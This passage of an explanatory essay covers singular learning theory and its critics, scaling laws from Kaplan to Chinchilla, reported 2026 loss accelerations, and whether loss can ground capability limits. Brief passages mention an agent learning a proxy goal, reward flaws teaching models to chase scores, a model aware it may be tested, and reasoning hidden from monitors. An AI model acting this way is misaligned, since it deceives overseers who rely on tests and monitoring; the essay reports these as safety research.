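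MacKinlay has followed this work closely. Besides his general note on singular learning theory, his notebook's front page lists one on estimating λ, subtitled "Singular Learning Theory's prodigy". Its summary describes the method as probing "a hot, tethered posterior". A note on degrees of freedom in neural networks discusses the learning coefficient alongside minimum description length, a pairing that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* develops. He also posted an unsuccessful application to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for career-transition funding. One of its two proposed projects was to estimate λ with Murfet at Timaeus, the research group where several of these papers originated.

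### Bayesian theorems and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems concern a Bayesian learner with a growing supply of data. Gradient descent holds one parameter setting at a time and often reuses examples, so a training step isn't equivalent to a new example. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection between the two processes an analogy. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) handles this mismatch in the usual way, by building a Bayesian model only in the neighborhood of each setting that training passes through. λ can then meaningfully describe where the network is, but this doesn't establish that free energy determines where it goes next. The best support for that stronger claim comes from small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, in which Chen and colleagues found sudden transitions under both Bayesian inference and gradient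 descent.

Joar Skalse, one of the theory's sharper critics, doesn't think the difference matters much, because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. A commenter on Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) disagrees, because networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes memorize the answers even when a general solution is available. Skalse replies that the memorizing solution has some posterior probability, so it should turn up occasionally. It would be useful to know whether it turns up more often than the posterior predicts, but neither gives a figure.

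The other idealization is unlimited data. In *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that estimates of λ are useful but mostly don't measure a singularity at realistic data sizes. His example is a network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 parameters that has to output zero. He splits its output into components, each of which typically contributes much less to the loss than the one before. With n examples, components that contribute less than about 1/n can't be detected. The number of detectable components grows with the square of log n, and the estimated λ grew in the same way in his experiment. It should level off at the singularity's coefficient only when n is astronomically large.

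Vaintrob put that coefficient at 64. A commenter showed that the true value is a lot smaller, and Watanabe wrote to make the same correction. Reaching a smaller value takes less data, so the example is weaker than it first looked, though Vaintrob maintains that the basic problem remains for wide networks. Another counterexample in the comments is a linear network, whose coefficient doesn't grow with width. Either way, the free energy is still about nL minus the logarithm of the volume at scale 1/n, even where a single exponent λ doesn't describe that volume. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes much the same point about experimenters who find an interesting thermodynamic quantity and then assume that a singularity explains it.

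### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Skalse mainly objects that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. He describes a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He argues that this model favors x⁴ over simpler fits to a single data point, because x⁴ stays the same under more changes to the parameters.

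That count looks wrong. Once there are enough data to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients imposes one condition, so λ = 5/2 both for x⁴ and for the constant 1. The multiplicity then favors the constant, with m = 11 against 7. But the example is easy to repair by writing the coefficient of x⁴ as 1 + u³. The excess loss then grows like u⁶ near u = 0, where the function is x⁴, so λ = 1/6 there, compared with λ = 1/2 near u = −1, where the function is zero. Watanabe's theorems apply to this model, and with little data the model would lean toward x⁴ for no good reason.

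In the comments, Murfet accepted the general point that the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to represent a function with a particular model, which can differ from how simple the function is in itself. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterized models can generalize at all, but it doesn't explain why neural networks do so on natural data. It does narrow that second question to why λ and a related quantity are small for neural networks on such data. He also agreed that some popular accounts had misled readers.

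Skalse's own explanation is that the map from parameters to functions already favors simple functions. For example, a single unit might have two inputs, each +1 or −1, and output the sign of b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If we draw b, w₁ and w₂ from a standard normal distribution, each of the two constant functions comes up 10.8 percent of the time, as does each function that copies or reverses one input. Each of the eight functions that single out one combination of inputs comes up 4.4 percent of the time. For large networks, Skalse claims, the probability of drawing a function falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so a function 20 bits simpler would be about a million times as common. Gradient descent then behaves roughly like a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data, much as in MacKinlay's own suggestion about parameter space.

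The two accounts are closer than the argument suggests, because both are about volume. The preference for short descriptions belongs to the part of the free energy that doesn't grow with n, which Watanabe's formula drops. A 20-bit advantage lowers the free energy by 13.9, about as much as reducing λ by 1.5 does at n = 10,000. The dropped term can easily decide the outcome when there is little data, which is the case Skalse cares about. He seems nearer to an answer on generalization, but his account is also incomplete, because it doesn't identify which kind of complexity a given architecture penalizes and it assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions. Skalse and Murfet agree that singular learning theory is more promising for explaining sudden changes during training.

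### Hopes for AI safety

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI to the steam engine, which people built and used before they had the science to prevent disasters. He hopes that singular learning theory can relate training data to the structures that form inside a model. Researchers could use that relation to interpret a trained model, or to choose data that produce the structure they want. According to the transcript, today's alignment techniques are existing training methods with different data, so a better understanding of how data affect models would be directly relevant to them. Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) pursues the goal of choosing data to produce a desired structure, and the local learning coefficient is one of the quantities it tries to control.

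If the cheese had always been in the corner in the cheese experiment, an agent that just went to the corner would have earned as much reward in training as one that looked for cheese. The Bayesian learner favors the policy with lower λ when two policies earn equal reward, so we should expect the agent that goes to the corner. Its designers would discover the problem only when the cheese was somewhere else. They might be able to tell from an estimate of λ that the policy was suspiciously simple, but not which goal the agent had learned.

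MacKinlay sees his game-theoretic work as a complement to this program. In his Future of Life Institute profile, he calls game-theoretic models "somewhat under-explored" and says one of their attractions is that they "incorporate action". Elliott and colleagues also bring action into singular learning theory, but for one agent in an environment with fixed rules. Game theory starts from the situation where two agents learn from each other. Each agent's regret then depends on what the other currently does, so the landscape whose volume singular learning theory measures keeps changing.

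## Scaling laws and the prediction of advanced AI

In singular learning theory, a fixed model's expected excess loss falls roughly as λ/n, so doubling the data halves it. Language models improve much more slowly. In one fit, doubling the training text removes only about 22 percent of the loss due to limited text. But the improvement is very regular over a very wide range of sizes, so companies can forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones.

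The pattern is a power law, a relation of the form y = a/x^α. Each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−α), however large x already is. The usual formula for language models has two such terms and a constant:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs.

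### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted separate power laws for how loss falls with parameters, data and compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). Their exponent for parameters was 0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper* quotes their finding that the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered very little within reasonable limits. They also calculated that a lab with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times bigger and use only 1.9 times as much data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

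In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported results from more than 400 models, finding instead that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, developers should use roughly 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did clearly better on a wide range of tasks.

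Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference on the learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking the training steps over a run. *Scaling Laws* explains that the 2020 experiments all used a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens, which made shorter runs look less effective than they were. This diagnosis may be wrong, because in 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and closed the gap by counting the compute in the network's last layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size. They found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

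The 2022 fit needed correcting too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of parameters and tokens by three methods. One was to fit the formula above, and the constants they published for it gave a different answer from the other two methods. For a budget of 6 × 10²³ operations, those constants imply about 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to data points recovered from a graph in the paper. The published constants matched those points poorly, and the published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's coauthors explained that the fitting routine had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

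### Dividing a fixed budget

Training takes about 6ND operations. Predicting each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations. A budget of 6 × 10²³ operations therefore fixes ND at 10²³. The corrected formula gives these losses for four combinations of N and D with that product.

| Parameters N | Tokens D | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss L |
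|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.014 |
| 74 billion | 1.35 trillion | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.973 |
| 280 billion | 357 billion | 0.050 | 0.124 | 1.991 |
| 1 trillion | 100 billion | 0.032 | 0.197 | 2.047 |

At the best split, making the model 1 percent bigger lowers the loss by as much as training on 1 percent fewer tokens raises it. In symbols, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Together with ND = 10²³, this gives N ≈ 74 billion, or about 18 tokens per parameter, close to what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

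Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. A lab with the best split could match the loss of the 280-billion-parameter model with about 54 percent of the compute. Even with the best split, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the loss above E. The 10-billion-parameter model has a higher loss than the 74-billion-parameter one, but it is a sensible choice for a company with many users because it costs about a seventh as much to run. This is one reason modern models are trained on so many more tokens than they have parameters.

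### Where the exponent might come from

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed an explanation for the exponent in 2020. A photograph of a teapot contains millions of pixel values. But if only the camera's direction (two numbers) and the brightness of the lamp vary, all possible photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of images. Suppose that real data lie on a surface with d dimensions, and that a network with N parameters divides it into a number of patches proportional to N, with a separate linear function on each. The width of a patch is then proportional to N^(−1/d). A linear function misses the curvature of the true one, so its error grows as the square of the width. Squaring that error to get the loss gives

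loss above the minimum ∝ (N^(−1/d))⁴ = N^(−4/d)

The exponent α is therefore 4/d. Halving this loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is a factor of 2 for d = 4, 16 for d = 16 and about 10,000 for d = 53.

The best evidence comes from artificial problems. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, varied the dimension d of the inputs, and found that the exponents followed 4/d. Real images provide some support too. In 2021 Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, including Kaplan and Sharma, found that merging the categories of an image-recognition task left the exponents unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed them considerably. We would expect this if the exponent depends mainly on the surface the inputs lie on.

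The theory fits language less well. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies d ≈ 53, and the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies d ≈ 11. Much of this discrepancy probably arises because the 2020 formula had no E term, so it fit a shallow power law to a curve that levels off. We can't use the exponent to measure d until we know how unpredictable text is, and independent estimates of d become unreliable when d is large. Text also consists of discrete symbols, so it may not lie on a smooth surface at all.

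In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues offered an alternative that doesn't require a surface. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, most useful first, and that the k-th skill matters in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A network with room for N skills lacks the rarer ones, whose shares add up to roughly N^(−α), which is another power law. Since both theories produce the same curve, we can't tell from a good fit which is right.

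### The break in 2026

A scaling law describes one training recipe, and its constants change if a lab finds better data or a better architecture. Companies look for such improvements all the time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders their first good look at the combined effect of these improvements by publishing the losses of the company's base models. These models have been pretrained on text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

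Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's post reports log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as L. OpenAI measured it on internal code that the models had not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model, scored 0.761. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token thus rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these losses are well below the E of 1.82 in the Chinchilla fit, because the fitted constants apply only to the text they came from, and code is easier to predict than most prose.

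*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By November the second line was about 0.10 below where the first would have been, a gap equal to more than four years of progress at the old pace. A lab that stays with one recipe and multiplies its compute by the same factor every year should instead see its loss fall more slowly each year, because each increase removes the same fraction of a shrinking amount of loss that can still be removed.

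The factor of seven probably overstates the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The first line therefore averages an early drop with a long plateau. The loss fell by about 0.057 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the recent pace is 2.7 times that.

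gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. On this reading, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model of that time as two years of research coming to fruition together. Such a failure is quite possible even if the scaling laws are sound, since, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes, scaling works only with very careful engineering.

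Anthropic's figures fit this reading fairly well. The same Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, released them on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the numbers. They come from a different test set, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 0.02 a year. It reached 0.237 with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (the article misdates it to September), so the pace had hardly changed. Only the unreleased models show a clear acceleration. The best of them had a loss of 0.225 in November, about twice the earlier pace since April.

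None of this shows whether the scaling laws have failed. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see training compute there instead. The answer also depends on E, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this code. Suppose the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and the Chinchilla exponents apply. If E is 0.5, the fall is equivalent to using 11 times as much compute, which a large company could plausibly reach in a year through bigger runs and better methods. If E is 0.7, it is equivalent to using about 860 times as much, and something in the training recipe must have changed a great deal.

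Mowshowitz mentions doubts about the measurement too. OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted it, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. The three losses correlated strongly, so the objection about code looks weak.

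### Does loss measure capability?

Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits based on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This requires some link between loss and what a model can do. Du et al. (2024) found a close link in smaller models. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did equally well on a range of tasks, and on some tasks performance rose above chance only once the loss fell below a threshold. Pachocki likewise reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

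The thresholds are visible mostly in hindsight. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This seems to be the most serious limit on using scaling laws to forecast advanced AI, because an engineer can predict that the next model will reach a loss of 0.70 without having any theory of what that model can do.

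Loss also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The link between loss and capability can also weaken in the other direction. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much as its loss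 did in 2026.

Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much capabilities improve without a fall in loss, by predicting each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading labs. That is very uncertain, as Ivanov says, because a cap would push labs to put much more effort into other ways of improving their models.

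Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train on a slightly different objective, without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

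The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which Kaplan thinks is riskier because a flaw in a single reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misalignment scores fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is thin evidence, because the comparison shows the effect of a bigger base model rather than of more reinforcement learning, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test. Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

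On the narrow question, Kaplan's argument is stronger. Loss is a good early warning, available before reinforcement learning begins, but it is a poor basis for a limit on its own. Kaplan proposes tracking it alongside capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does.

### MacKinlay on compute and spending

In undated comments on LessWrong, MacKinlay discusses a deliberately abstract model of his own, possibly the one in his post "Who computes?", which tracks the total computation used over time. Responding to the point that better algorithms achieve more with each unit of computation, he says he thinks this total captures some of the effect. To include the rest, he would need to know how much past computing improves later computing, and he says it isn't clear how many such gains remain.

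Nobody has a good answer, but researchers have estimated past gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, and some improvements help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one technique saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The 3.7 could therefore be much too low for the largest models.

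Algorithmic gains also weaken the link between the size of a training run and the capability of the resulting model. 机器之心 reports that McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California's and New York's laws on frontier AI apply. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This supports MacKinlay's choice to add up compute over time instead of looking at single runs.

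MacKinlay suggests treating software as a "self-excitation term", as in a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use it to model aftershocks. If ten algorithmic advances a year occur independently, and every advance, including the triggered ones, sets off 0.5 more on average, the total settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 a year. If each sets off 0.9 more, the total settles at 100, and at 1 or more it keeps growing. Pachocki's suggestion that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027 amounts to a forecast that the average number set off by each advance will rise steeply. MacKinlay has only sketched the idea, and the hard part would be estimating that average before it gets close to 1.

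He also says it is very important, and very difficult, to tell which gains help capability more than safety. He chose an abstract model partly to avoid this question by averaging over it. But he suspects that the answer is path dependent, varying with which algorithms arrive with which hardware or under which geopolitical regime, and says the model would be unhelpful in that case. Kaplan's third objection provides a possible example. Two labs with equal budgets could reach the same capability score, one through a larger base model and the other through more reinforcement learning. They would look identical in a model that tracks only spending, but if Kaplan is right, the second lab's system would be more dangerous.
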